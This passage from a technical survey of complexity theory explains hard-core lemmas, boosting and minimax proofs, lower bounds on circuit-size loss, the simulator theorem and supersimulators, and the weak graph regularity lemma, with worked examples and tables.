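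The same procedure, which learning theorists would call a smooth boosting algorithm, also gives some information about where a hard function is hard. If f is δ-hard for large enough circuits, then at some round no small circuit can beat the required margin, and the current distribution is hard-core. That distribution also has a compact description in terms of f and the earlier testers. However, recognising that round requires knowing that no small circuit beats the margin. The method is therefore constructive only if something else can find such a circuit at each round or establish that none exists.

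Vadhan and Zheng also raise the density from Nisan's δ to 2δ, with a rule of Holenstein's that replaces the majority vote. Suppose a mixture of testers is right with probability above 1/2 + ε under every 2δ-dense distribution. Let a(x) be the probability that it is right on x, and let 1/2 + φ be the highest value of a(x) among the 2δ2^n inputs on which it does worst. The new predictor is right on x with probability

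1/2 + (a(x) - 1/2)/(2φ),

cut off at 0 and 1. It needs no knowledge of f, because it only exaggerates the mixture's preference for one label over the other.

This predictor is always right outside the worst 2δ2^n inputs. On those inputs, a(x) - 1/2 averages more than ε and φ is at most 1/2, so the predictor is right with probability above 1/2 + ε on average. Its total error is therefore below 2δ(1/2 - ε), which is less than δ.

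### The dispute over the ordinary minimax theorem

Vadhan and Zheng list a larger loss in circuit size than necessary among the drawbacks of proofs from the ordinary minimax theorem. Those proofs sample circuits at random from the optimal mixture and need more of them than the rounds produce. For n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the table gives the number of circuits and roughly how large the circuits in the conclusion can be if f is δ-hard for circuits of 10^12 gates. These sizes ignore the gates that combine the circuits' answers.

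| How the proof chooses the circuits | Number of circuits | In this case | Gates left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random list, right on every good input | n ln 2/(2ε²) | 34,658 | 29 million |
| Random list, with a few mistakes allowed | 2 ln(1/(εδ))/ε² | 1,382 | 720 million |
| Rounds with updates and projections | log(1/δ)/ε², times a constant | 664, times a constant | 1.5 billion, divided by the constant |

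Skórski argues that the ordinary minimax theorem can match the last row, and reads Vadhan and Zheng as suggesting that this might be impossible. He attributes the loss in earlier proofs to their requirement that the list approximating the optimal mixture be accurate on every or nearly every input. A dense distribution cannot put much weight on a few inputs, so the error only needs to be small on average, in a suitable sense.

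Let M(x) be the average output of the full mixture, with labels -1 and +1, and let L(x) be the average output of a list of k testers. For a δ-dense distribution D, let r(x) be the ratio of D(x) to the uniform probability. By Hölder's inequality, the success probabilities of the mixture and the list under D differ by at most

(1/2) · E[r(x)^q]^(1/q) · E[|L(x) - M(x)|^p]^(1/p),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and x is uniformly random. The ratio r averages 1 and never exceeds 1/δ, which bounds the factor with r by δ^(-1/p). Standard results on approximating averages give a list for which the remaining factor is on the order of √(p/k). Choosing p = 2 log(1/δ) makes δ^(-1/p) equal to √2. A list of length on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² then keeps the whole difference below ε.

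This calculation supports Skórski on the size loss. His disagreement with Vadhan and Zheng is narrower than it sounds, because they also trace the loss to the random choice of the list rather than to von Neumann's theorem. Skórski treats only circuits, so his argument does not replace their theorem for algorithms.

He also presents his proof as reaching density 2δ without the additional trick in Vadhan and Zheng's proof, but this claim is less convincing. His sketch requires that every small circuit with real-valued output do no better than guessing on some set of density 2δ, which he calls "not hard to see". For a circuit that outputs -1 or +1, the earlier construction, which builds the set from the circuit's mistakes, is enough. For an average of circuits, the natural proof has to scale up the output and truncate it, as Holenstein's rule does.

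### One distribution for every margin

The improved hard-core lemma of Ben-David and Blais removes the dependence of the hard distribution on ε. If f is δ-hard for circuits of size S, they obtain one δ-dense distribution that works for every ε > 0 at once. Under it, every circuit of size at most

cε²S/log(1/δ)

is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where c is an absolute constant. Their proof follows Nisan's but uses a minimax theorem for ratios. Circuits of all sizes take part, and the payoff compares a circuit's size with a score for its predictions.

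The score has to grow in proportion to the number of circuits combined. The margin ε grows more slowly, since a majority vote needs on the order of 1/ε² circuits to become reliable. Ben-David and Blais therefore let a circuit output a forecast p, its probability that the label is 1. The score is 1 - √((1 - p)/p) if the label is 1 and 1 - √(p/(1 - p)) if it is 0. A forecast of 1/2 always scores 0, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 2/3 if the label is 1 and -2 if it is 0.

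One can combine k independent forecasts by multiplying their odds. A score falls short of 1 by the square root of the odds against the true label, so these shortfalls also multiply. If each forecast has expected score σ, the combination has expected score 1 - (1 - σ)^k, which is above 0.85 when k = 2/σ. The expected shortfall drops below δ when k exceeds ln(1/δ)/σ, which matches the logarithm in the bound.

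Suppose that under every δ-dense distribution some circuit had a small size relative to its score. The ratio theorem would give one mixture of circuits with small size relative to its score under all of these distributions, and combining copies would give a circuit of size S that contradicts the hardness of f. So there is a single δ-dense distribution under which every circuit needs size at least on the order of S/log(1/δ) times its score. A circuit that is right with probability 1/2 + ε can produce forecasts with expected score at least 2ε², so its size must be at least on the order of ε²S/log(1/δ). The same distribution works for every ε because its choice did not depend on ε.

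Sometimes no single distribution is hardest at every margin. Ben-David and Blais give an example where hardness is the number of input bits an algorithm must read. The first bit determines whether the answer is the parity of m other bits or the majority of m² others. In the worst case, even a tiny advantage over guessing takes about m reads because of the parity inputs, and reliable answers take on the order of m² reads because of the majority inputs. But two reads are enough for some tiny advantage on any distribution that includes majority inputs, and m + 1 reads always give the exact answer on any distribution that leaves them out.

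### The unavoidable loss in circuit size

Luca Trevisan asked whether the hard-core lemma itself requires a loss in circuit size, or whether only the known proofs do. Chi-Jen Lu, Shi-Chun Tsai and Hsin-Lung Wu had shown that a restricted class of proofs, which they called strongly black-box, must lose a factor on the order of 1/ε². They thought that proving this without the restriction would require circuit lower bounds far beyond current techniques.

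Blanc and colleagues proved that the lemma itself requires this loss. For every ε and every large enough s, there is a function that every circuit of size s gets wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Yet for every distribution of constant density, some circuit of size on the order of ε²s computes the function correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Their proof uses a counting argument, which avoids the obstacle that Lu and colleagues saw but does not give an explicit function.

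Their proof starts with the majority function on k bits and a simpler measure of complexity, the number of input bits that a predictor reads. A predictor that reads k/2 bits agrees with the majority on at most about 75% of inputs, so the function is mildly hard for such predictors. Even a single bit is slightly informative. For k = 101, each bit agrees with the majority on about 54% of inputs.

A dense distribution cannot remove this advantage. If the bits are written as -1 and +1, multiplying each by the majority value and adding the products gives the absolute value of their sum, which is typically around √k. Only a small fraction of inputs have a sum much closer to zero, so a distribution of constant density cannot put most of its probability on them. Under any such distribution, some bit agrees with the majority with probability at least 1/2 plus a constant times 1/√k. If ε is that margin,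 a predictor needs only one bit to reach it, which matches the order of ε²k because ε is on the order of 1/√k. High accuracy takes more than k/2 bits.

To turn the result about bits into one about gates, Blanc and colleagues replace each bit with a separate, hard-to-compute function of its own block of n input bits. Computing one of these functions takes on the order of 2^n/n gates and gives the margin ε. Showing that high accuracy takes on the order of k · 2^n/n gates is harder, because a circuit might approximate many of the functions with few gates each instead of computing a few exactly. They prove that this strategy reduces the number of gates by at most a constant factor.

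The same paper shows that turning a learner that has a margin ε on all dense distributions into an accurate one can multiply the number of labelled examples needed (the sample complexity) by 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the same kind of function, but the size-loss theorem does not follow from this result, and Blanc and colleagues call the two incomparable.

Kumar has a shorter proof that covers more cases. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues, with its dependence on input length written out, covers no circuit sizes when ε = 1/√n. Kumar's theorem still covers nearly the full range of sizes when ε is exponentially small, although it requires s to exceed 1/ε² by an arbitrarily small polynomial factor. His hard function is a random function of the first k input bits. Its small predictor divides the k-bit strings into blocks of about 1/ε² and guesses one label per block. In a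 random block, one label typically outnumbers the other by about the square root of the block's size, which gives an advantage of about ε. With a further pseudorandom adjustment, the method works under every distribution, so his lower bound does not depend on density.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, these results show that a loss on the order of 100 is unavoidable for some functions, while the best proofs lose on the order of 664, with unspecified constants in both figures. The two bounds differ by a factor of log(1/δ), which is about 6.6 here but grows without limit as δ shrinks. Kumar conjectures that the lemma requires this factor too, but the question is still open.

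## Replacing any function by a simple one that bounded testers cannot tell apart

The hard-core lemma requires a function that is hard for circuits of some size, but the theorem of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan applies to any bounded function g. It states that there is a function h, called a *simulator* for g, that is only moderately more complex than the testers and that none of them can distinguish from g.

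### The simulator theorem

The theorem appears in the 2009 paper by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. It allows any finite domain, any distribution on that domain, any class F of testers with values between 0 and 1, and any ε > 0. For every function g with values between 0 and 1, there is a function h with values in the same range and the same mean, such that

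|E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))]| ≤ ε for every c in F.

The complexity of h relative to F is polynomial in 1/ε. A function has complexity at most C relative to F if one can compute it from at most C testers in F with at most C operations. The allowed operations are addition, multiplication, multiplication by a constant and comparison with a threshold. The bound on h's complexity does not depend on the size of the domain or the complexity of g. If F consists of the circuits of size s, then h has a circuit whose size is s times a polynomial in 1/ε.

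The range from 0 to 1 is not essential. Both proofs use values between -1 and 1, where 0 stands for a fair coin, and the rest of this section does the same.

The theorem also covers a g that assigns each n-bit string a random label of -1 or +1. The constant function h = 0, which corresponds to a fair coin toss for every label, is then almost certainly a simulator. For a fixed tester c, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that |E[c(x)g(x)]| exceeds ε by 2e^(-ε²2^n/2). This is small enough for a union bound over all circuits of size s, as long as s log s is well below ε²2^n. So a simulator can be indistinguishable from g to these testers without predicting g's labels.

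In additive combinatorics, theorems of this kind usually appear as decompositions of g into a low-complexity function h and a remainder g - h that is nearly uncorrelated with every tester.

The title of the paper refers to a consequence for probability distributions. Let D be a distribution that is δ-dense in the uniform distribution on n-bit strings. D may be impossible to sample from efficiently. The corresponding measure, g(x) = δ2^n · D(x), has values between 0 and 1. Applying the theorem to g with εδ in place of ε gives a simulator h with the same mean δ. Dividing h by its total weight gives a distribution M, which is also δ-dense. The averages of any tester c on D and M differ by |E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))]|/δ, which is at most ε. As in Vadhan and Zheng's algorithm, one can sample from M by drawing random strings x and accepting each with probability h(x), which takes 1/δ attempts on average.

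This result is interesting because M is dense. Elad Verbin pointed out to Trevisan and colleagues that a short list of random samples from D would also be indistinguishable from D, but such a list would be extremely sparse.

### The proof from a game

The first of the two proofs, like Nisan's, uses a zero-sum game. One player chooses a simple function h, meaning one with values between -1 and 1, the same mean as g, and complexity relative to F of at most some t on the order of log(1/ε)/ε². The other player chooses a tester c, which may be a member of F or the negation of one, and receives E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))].

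There are infinitely many simple functions, since their constants can be any real numbers. The minimax theorem still extends to this game, because on a finite domain each function is a finite list of values, and the payoff is linear in the values of h and in those of c. So either some mixture of simple functions gives every tester a payoff of at most ε/2, or some mixture of testers has a payoff above ε/2 against every simple function. Such a mixture of testers would be a universal tester, because it would distinguish g from all simple functions at once.

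No universal tester exists. Suppose there were one, a mixture of testers with average output u(x) on input x. If we sample on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² testers from the mixture, some list we could draw has an average that differs from u by at most ε/10, averaged over the inputs. Since g and h never differ by more than 2, using the list instead of u lowers the payoff by at most ε/5. Rounding the list's average down to a multiple of ε/10 lowers the payoff by at most another ε/5. The rounded tester v therefore has a payoff of more than ε/10 against every simple function.

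But v takes only about 20/ε different values, so the domain splits into that many level sets, and v is constant on each. Let h(x) be the average of g over the level set that contains x. Then g and h have the same average on every level set, so E[v(x)g(x)] = E[v(x)h(x)], and v has advantage exactly 0 against h. The function h is also simple, because we can compute it by adding up the outputs of the listed testers, comparing the sum with thresholds to find the level set, and looking up one stored constant. So h contradicts the claim that v has advantage more than ε/10 against every simple function.

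The complexity of g does not matter because the payoff of v depends on g only through g's averages on about 20/ε level sets, and a simple function can store that many numbers.

In the eight-input example, let g be the function f from the table. Tester c1 has two level sets, {1, 2, 3, 7, 8} and {4, 5, 6}, on which f averages 3/5 and -1. Tester c1 cannot distinguish the function with these values from f at all, but c2 distinguishes them with advantage 3/10. An even mixture of c1 and c2 has three level sets, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, on which f averages +1, -1 and 0. The function h with these values equals f on inputs 1 to 6 and is 0 on inputs 7 and 8. Neither tester can distinguish h from f at all.

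With universal testers ruled out, there must be a mixture of simple functions that holds every tester to at most ε/2. This mixture may contain too many functions to be simple itself, so the proof samples again. The average of another list, also on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² functions, is close enough to the mixture that no tester earns more than 3ε/5. Because the tester player can also choose negations, this bounds the absolute value as well. Each function on the list has complexity up to t, so the complexity of their average is on the order of

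log²(1/ε)/ε⁴.

### The iterative proof

The second proof builds the simulator directly. It starts with h = 0 and looks for a tester c, again from F or the negation of one, with

E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))] > ε.

If some tester c distinguishes g from h, the procedure replaces h with h + εc and repeats the search. Otherwise, h is indistinguishable from g and the procedure stops.

An energy argument bounds the number of steps. The energy is the mean squared error E[(g(x) - h(x))²], which is at most 1 at the start and never negative. Adding εc to h lowers it by

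2ε · E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))] - ε² · E[c(x)²].

The first term is more than 2ε², and the second is at most ε² because c(x) lies between -1 and 1. Each step therefore lowers the energy by more than ε², so there are fewer than 1/ε² steps. The simulator is ε times a sum of fewer than 1/ε² testers.

Trevisan and colleagues adapted this argument from Frieze and Kannan's proof of the weak regularity lemma, where the testers are pairs of vertex sets in a graph. Like the boosting proofs of the hard-core lemma, the argument gives an algorithm only if there is a way to find a successful tester whenever one exists.

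In the eight-input example with ε = 1/4, the procedure stops after three steps. The advantages in the table are the values of E[c(x)(f(x) - h(x))].

| Step | h on 1 to 3 | h on 4 to 6 | h on 7 and 8 | Advantage of c1 | Advantage of c2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Add c1/4 | 1/4 | -1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 11/16 |
| Add c2/4 | 1/2 | -1/2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
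| Add c1/4 | 3/4 | -3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 |

The general bound allows up to 16 steps. Each step here lowers the error by at least 1/8, twice the guaranteed 1/16. As ε shrinks, the result approaches (c1 + c2)/2, the same simulator as before. It equals f on inputs 1 to 6 and is 0 on inputs 7 and 8.

It is also the only function of the outputs of c1 and c2 that is perfectly indistinguishable from f. Any function of those outputs has the same value on 7 and 8. Since f is +1 on one and -1 on the other, that value must be 0. Matching f's correlation with both testers then forces the values +1 and -1 on the other inputs.

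For ε = 0.1, the iterative proof needs at most 100 testers, whereas log²(1/ε)/ε⁴ is about 110,000. The exponent of ε can also matter in cryptography, for example in simulators that output ℓ bits of side information about an input. A minimax proof by Dimitar Jetchev and Krzysztof Pietrzak gives simulators of size on the order of 2^(4ℓ)s/ε⁴, and *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) improves this to 2^(5ℓ)s/ε². For one bit of side information and ε = 2^(-60), the bounds are about 2^244 · s and 2^125 · s. On 256-bit inputs, a complete table of answers has only 2^256 entries, so the older bound is useless once s exceeds about 4,000 gates.

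### Keeping the simulator in range

The procedure above can produce values of h as large as 1/ε. Values outside [-1, 1] do not describe a randomised label, and converting h into a measure could produce negative weights. The full proof therefore keeps a running sum r and takes h(x) to be r(x) truncated at -1 and 1. It compares testers with h but adds εc to the untruncated r.

The mean squared error is then no longer enough to count the steps. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, on some input, g is 0.5 and r is 1.5, so h is 1. If the next tester outputs -1, r falls to 1.4, which is closer to g, but h stays at 1 and the squared error on this input does not change.

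Trevisan and colleagues solve this by adding an overflow term to the energy, which becomes

E[(g - h)² + 2(h - r)(g - h)].

Expanding the squares shows that the expression inside the brackets equals (g - r)² - (h - r)², the squared distance from r to g minus the squared distance from r to the allowed range. It is never negative, because g lies in the range and h is the point of the range nearest to r. In the example, it falls from 1 - 0.25 = 0.75 to 0.81 - 0.16 = 0.65, even though h does not change.

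The rest of the proof looks at one input at a time. If r changes by d, then (g - r)² changes by exactly 2d(r - g) + d². The other square, (h - r)², is a convex function of r with slope 2(r - h), so it changes by at least 2d(r - h). The difference between the two squares therefore changes by at most

2d(h - g) + d².

If we set d = εc(x) and average over the inputs, we find that each step still lowers the energy by more than 2ε² - ε² = ε². There are therefore still at most 1/ε² steps, and the simulator is a single sum followed by a single truncation. An earlier version of the paper, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) released as a technical report under the same title, uses a more complicated argument that gives a bound of 8/ε² steps.

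One can also truncate h itself after every step and add the next tester to the truncated function. The proof then needs only the plain mean squared error, because moving a value to the nearest point of the range never takes it further from g. However, the resulting simulator contains nested truncations, one for every step.

In either version of the procedure, h can have a different mean from g. If F contains the constant 1, the means differ by at most ε. Mixing h with the constant 1 or -1 in the right proportion makes the means equal and changes h by at most ε on average, so every tester's advantage stays below 2ε.

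### How well the simulator approximates the function

Trevisan and colleagues describe h as essentially the best efficiently computable approximation to g when the values of g are all -1 or +1. Their precise result allows h to be up to twice as inaccurate as the best tester:

E[|h(x) - g(x)|] ≤ 2 · E[|c(x) - g(x)|] + ε for every c in F.

The expectation on the left is twice the probability that a random label with mean h(x) differs from g(x).

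The proof starts from the identity E[|c - g|] = 1 - E[cg], which holds because g is always -1 or +1. It then splits E[cg] into E[c(g - h)]/2 and E[c(g + h)]/2. Indistinguishability limits the first part to ε/2. The second part is at most E[|g + h|]/2, which equals 1 - E[|g - h|]/2. Putting these together gives

E[|c - g|] ≥ E[|h - g|]/2 - ε/2,

which is the inequality above in another form.

The introduction to the 2009 paper states this inequality backwards, as an upper bound on the tester's error. A random g is a counterexample. Its simulator h = 0 has an error of 1, so the printed version would limit every small circuit's error to about 1/2, when every small circuit actually has an error close to 1.

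The factor of 2 is unavoidable if all we know about h is that the testers cannot distinguish it from g. In the eight-input example, let h agree with f on inputs 1 to 6 but have the opposite sign on 7 and 8. Each tester gives the same output on 7 and 8, so the two mistakes cancel and neither tester has any advantage. The error of h is 1/2, twice the error of each tester, which is 1/4. The simulator that is 0 on inputs 7 and 8 also has an error of 1/4.

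In the 2009 version, inputs where the simulator h is too high are indistinguishable from inputs where it is too low. In the same example, these are inputs 8 and 7, which neither tester can tell apart. This balance of errors also leads from the simulator theorem to the hard-core lemma. According to the 2008 version, roughly speaking, inputs on which h is wrong are indistinguishable from inputs on which it is right. This is false in the example, because c1 is +1 on both 7 and 8 but averages 0 on inputs 1 to 6.

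### Why simulators are larger than their testers

A simulator that circuit testers of size s cannot distinguish from g may need a circuit of size on the order of s/ε², plus the gates that combine the testers' outputs. Trevisan and colleagues show that some functions have no simulator much smaller than the testers, so in general no simulator of fixed polynomial size can be indistinguishable from g to testers of every polynomial size.

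Their counterexample uses hash functions with limited independence. A family of functions is *t-wise independent* if a random member's values on any t different inputs are independent coin tosses. Polynomials of degree below t over a field with 2^n elements provide such a family, and a circuit can evaluate each with about t multiplications and additions.

Let t be larger than s by a logarithmic factor, and let g be a random member of the family. A version of the Chernoff bound applies because g is random enough, so for any fixed function h, the probability that the correlation E[g(x)h(x)] exceeds 0.1 is tiny. A union bound over all h with circuits of size s then shows that some g in the family has correlation at most 0.1 with every such h.

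Yet g has a circuit of size s times a polynomial in n, so g can serve as a tester. Since E[g(x)g(x)] = 1, this tester has an advantage of at least 0.9 against every simulator of size s. The paper states the result for every s ≥ n, but s must also be well below 2^n. Otherwise every function would have a circuit of size s, and g would be its own simulator.

The technical report gives a second argument, based on a result of Trevisan and Vadhan about randomness extractors. For any size C that is not too close to exponential in n, they constructed an extractor that turns samples from any high-min-entropy distribution into a nearly fair bit, provided a circuit of size C can sample the distribution. The extractor has a circuit of size polynomial in C. Let D be the uniform distribution on the inputs that the extractor maps to 1, or on those it maps to 0, whichever set is larger. D has high min-entropy,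 but the extractor's output on it is constant. The output is nearly fair on any simulator for D that has high min-entropy and that a circuit of size C can sample. The extractor is therefore a tester that distinguishes D from every such simulator.

Yi-Hsiu Chen, Kai-Min Chung and Jyun-Jie Liao proved a third lower bound in 2018. They showed that a simulator that uses the testers only as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times, which matches the iterative proof.

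This growth in size is harmless for many purposes. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, prove a stronger version of the theorem with the same kind of increase. They note that the increase does not prevent applications in complexity theory and cryptography, where polynomial factors rarely matter.

### Simulators that withstand larger testers

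Despite these lower bounds, Dwork and Tankala (2025) show in *Supersimulators* that every function has a simulator indistinguishable from it, even to testers much larger than the simulator. For every function g from n-bit strings to {0, 1}, every whole number k and every ε > 0, there is a size s and a simulator h of size at most s such that no tester of size up to s^k distinguishes h from g with advantage above ε. The size s depends on g, but it lies between n and a bound that depends only on n, k and ε. For constant k and ε, this bound is polynomial in n.

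The difference from the impossible version of the theorem is in the order of the quantifiers.

| Statement | True? |
|---|---|
| For every size s and every g, some h of size about s/ε² withstands all testers of size s. | Yes |
| For every size s and every g, some h of size s withstands all testers of size s³. | No |
| For every g, there is a size s below a common bound for which some h of size s withstands all testers of size s³. | Yes |

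The hash functions refute only the second statement, because g is chosen after the simulator size s is fixed. Simulators of size s fail for this g, but g has a circuit only moderately larger than s. At that larger size, g can serve as its own simulator, which no tester of any size can distinguish from g.

The proof of the third statement uses the iterative procedure with a class of testers that grows at every step. Dwork and Tankala work with values between 0 and 1 and start with the simulator h = 1/2. If h has size at most S, they look for a tester of size up to S^k with an advantage above ε. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise they add ε times the tester to h, truncate the result to the allowed range and round it slightly. The size bound then grows to about S + S^k.

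The energy argument still works because it doesn't require the testers to come from the same class. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1/4, and each step lowers it by at least 3ε²/4, after allowing for rounding, so there are at most 1/(3ε²) steps. A function cannot be bad at every one of the rapidly growing sizes, because the error would eventually have to fall below zero. The step at which the procedure stops depends on g, so s does too.

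The black-box lower bound does not rule this out either. A supersimulator uses only testers that were allowed at earlier, smaller sizes, but the testers it fools at the end can be larger than the simulator itself.

Each step raises the bound on the size s to about the k-th power, so after i steps it is around n^(k^i). Dwork and Tankala give the example of k = 100 and ε = 1/10, for which s is at most n^(10^300). This is polynomial in n, but every function on n bits has a circuit of at most about 2^n gates, so the bound is trivial unless n is above roughly 10^303. For k = 2 and ε = 1/4, the procedure takes at most five steps and the bound is about n^32. For 1,000-bit inputs, that is 10^96 gates, far fewer than the 10^301 entries in a full table but still far too many to build. If ε shrinks as n grows, the bound soon stops being polynomial.

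Dwork and Tankala also give a construction in which the error shrinks as the simulators grow. It applies the theorem repeatedly, each time with a smaller ε and against testers much larger than the last simulator. Within 1/α rounds, the mean squared errors of two successive simulators differ by at most α. A further condition on the simulators then ensures that these two are close as functions. Testers of any chosen size relative to the earlier simulator cannot distinguish the later one from the original function, up to an error that can shrink as fast as desired. Dwork and Tankala borrowed this technique from work on graph regularity.

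Supersimulators were already implicit in a 2021 paper on algorithmic fairness by Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim and colleagues, in which each tester receives the simulator's own code as an input. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) traces a related result to 2018 work on cryptographic key agreement. It also adapts the 2021 proof so that the simulator is a single sum truncated once, rather than at every step.

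Letting s depend on g is acceptable in some applications. Suppose an observer receives m independent samples, all from a distribution D0 or all from a distribution D1, and has to decide which. Dwork and Tankala replace D0 and D1 with stand-ins that small circuits cannot distinguish from the originals. The best advantage of any observer on the stand-ins, however powerful, equals the best advantage of small circuits on D0 and D1, up to an error of mε. With an ordinary simulator, the lower and upper bounds in this comparison hold for circuit sizes that differ by a factor on the order of m/ε². A supersimulator gives both bounds for the same size.

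In the 2026 paper, Dwork and Tankala show that, from a few labelled samples, a small circuit can test essentially only those properties of a Boolean function that depend just on its averages over the parts of some efficiently computable partition of the inputs, and that it can test all of these. To find the partition, they build a simulator that the testing circuit cannot tell apart from the original function, and neither can distinguishers slightly larger than the simulator itself. The 2009 theorem cannot guarantee indistinguishability against these larger distinguishers, so the proof needs a supersimulator.

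## Weak regularity of graphs and proofs by partition

The simulator theorem allows any finite domain, so g can also record which pairs of vertices in a graph form an edge. The simulator is then a weighted graph with a simple structure, and the theorem becomes the weak regularity lemma. In *Quick Approximation to Matrices and Applications*, Frieze and Kannan (1999) worked with matrices and wanted fast approximation algorithms. They approximated an m × n matrix A, with entries between -1 and 1, by a sum D of simple matrices of rank 1. For any choice of rows and columns, the sum of the corresponding entries of A - D has absolute value at most εmn.

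### Matching every cut

Let G be a graph on a set V of N vertices. For subsets S and T of V, let e(S, T) be the number of pairs (u, v) with u in S and v in T that form an edge. If G is weighted, e(S, T) is the sum of the weights of these pairs. The *cut distance* between two graphs on V is the largest difference between their values of e(S, T), over all S and T, divided by N².

Fox, Lovász and Zhao (2018) state the lemma for graphs in *A fast new algorithm for weak graph regularity*. For every ε > 0, one can divide the vertices of any graph G into at most 2^(2/ε²) parts so that G is within cut distance ε of the weighted graph in which each pair of vertices has weight equal to the edge density between their parts. The bound on the number of parts does not depend on the number of vertices.

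For a random graph, one part is enough. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each pair of 1,000 vertices to decide whether it is an edge, and compare the result with the constant weight 1/2. Two disjoint sets S and T have at most N²/4 pairs between them, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the constant is wrong about e(S, T) by more than εN² with probability at most

2e^(-8ε²N²).

There are at most 3^N ways to choose S and T. For ε = 0.012, the probabilities add up to less than 10^(-20), so the constant almost certainly gives the number of edges across every such cut to within 12,000. Between two sets of 500 vertices, where we expect about 125,000 edges, this is an error of less than 10%.

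Yet the weight 1/2 gives no information about whether any particular pair is an edge. It can also have a large relative error on small cuts. If S is a single vertex and T is the set of its roughly 500 neighbours, every pair between them is an edge, so the true count is twice the estimate. The lemma allows this because the error is only about 250 edges, or 0.025% of N².

### The contrast with Szemerédi's lemma

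Endre Szemerédi's older regularity lemma gives much more detail. Two parts X and Y form an *ε-regular pair* if the edge density between any subsets X' of X and Y' of Y that contain at least a fraction ε of their parts is within ε of the density between X and Y. The lemma divides the vertices into k parts of nearly equal size, with k bounded in terms of ε alone, so that all but at most εk² of the pairs of parts are ε-regular.

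Szemerédi's lemma controls the edges between almost every pair of parts, while the weak lemma only bounds the total error over the whole graph. With k equal parts, two parts have N²/k² vertex pairs between them, which is far below the permitted error εN² when k is large. *Graph removal lemmas* (2012) explains that weak regularity gives the approximate number of triangles or other small subgraphs in the whole graph, while Szemerédi's lemma also gives the number between particular parts that are pairwise regular.

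Szemerédi's lemma has to allow some irregular pairs. Conlon and Fox (2011), in *Bounds for graph regularity and removal lemmas*, illustrate this with the half-graph, which has vertices a1, ..., ar and b1, ..., br and an edge between ai and bj whenever i ≤ j. Suppose we cut each side into k consecutive runs of equal length. Two runs in different positions have either all possible edges between them or none. Two runs in the same position have about half of them, but the first half of the a-run has every edge to the second half of the b-run, while the second half of the a-run has none to the first half of the b-run. These k pairs of runs are irregular, and any other partition into k parts also has at least on the order of k irregular pairs. They are harmless for weak regularity, because they contain only 1/k of the vertex pairs between the two sides.

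The stronger guarantee also needs far more parts. The known proofs of Szemerédi's lemma bound their number by a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height is polynomial in 1/ε. A tower of height 5 equals 2^65,536. Timothy Gowers showed that some graphs need a tower-type number of parts, and *A tight lower bound for Szemerédi's regularity lemma* (2014) raises the necessary height to a constant times 1/ε². For weak regularity, Conlon and Fox show that some graphs need 2^(c/ε²) parts for a constant c > 0, so the upper bound 2^(2/ε²) is optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

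Even that bound is 2^200 for ε = 0.1, more than the number of vertices in any practical graph. In practice, the short description of the approximating graph is more useful than the bound on the number of parts.

### From the simulator to the parts

Trevisan and colleagues derive the lemma almost entirely by translating graphs into functions on vertex pairs. The domain is the set of vertex pairs with the uniform distribution, and g(u, v) is 1 if u and v form an edge and 0 otherwise. For all vertex sets S and T, there is a tester c that outputs 1 on (u, v) if u is in S and v is in T, and 0 otherwise. Then E[c(u, v)g(u, v)] = e(S, T)/N², so a weighted graph h is ε-indistinguishable from g exactly when its cut distance from G is at most ε.

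The iterative proof starts from the constant 1/2, which has mean squared error 1/4, and adds fewer than 1/(4ε²) testers to build h. The proof need not truncate h, because weights outside the range from 0 to 1 do no harm here. For ε = 0.1, a constant and at most 24 testers are enough for a graph of any size. Each tester is a complete bipartite graph between S and T, apart from the pairs where the two sets overlap.

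If h uses k testers, it involves 2k vertex sets. We partition the vertices by placing two in the same part if they belong to the same sets. There are at most 2^(2k) parts, since each vertex is either inside or outside each set. With one tester, for example, the four parts contain the vertices in both S and T, only in S, only in T, and in neither. Each tester in h is constant on the pairs between any two given parts, so h is too.

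The lemma uses the true densities between parts, which may differ from the weights in h. Vadhan and Zheng show that replacing the weights with the densities, which gives a graph h', at most doubles the error. If S and T are unions of whole parts, h' agrees with G on e(S, T), so h and h' differ there by at most εN². For other sets S and T, let S* be a random set that includes each whole part with probability equal to the fraction of it that lies in S, and build T* independently in the same way from T. Since h and h' are constant between parts, the expected value of e(S*, T*) in each graph equals e(S, T) in that graph. The difference between h and h' on S and T is therefore at most εN², because it is an average of differences on unions of whole parts.

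So h' is within cut distance 2ε of G. Running the procedure with ε/2 in place of ε reduces this distance to at most ε and uses fewer than 1/ε² testers, which gives the stated bound of 2^(2/ε²) parts.

For sparse graphs this bound is wasteful. If only a fraction d of the vertex pairs are edges, Vadhan and Zheng's version needs

exp(O((d/ε)² log(1/d)))

parts. When d = 2ε, this is polynomial in 1/ε instead of exponential in 1/ε².

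The iterative procedure also needs a way to find successful testers among the 4^N pairs of vertex sets. Fox and colleagues avoid searching all the pairs by using a test based on singular values. Their algorithm either verifies that the current approximation is good enough or finds sets S and T where it is wrong by at least ε^8 N²/100. These sets may be far from the worst ones, so the final approximating graph uses on the order of 1/ε^16 testers instead of 1/ε², but the algorithm is deterministic and runs in time N² times a polynomial in 1/ε. They use it to count the copies of any fixed graph with v vertices to within εN^v.

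### Refining a partition

One can also prove the weak regularity lemma without first building h. The proof starts with all the vertices in one part. Whenever the current partition P fails because of some sets S and T, the proof uses both sets to split every part into at most four pieces.

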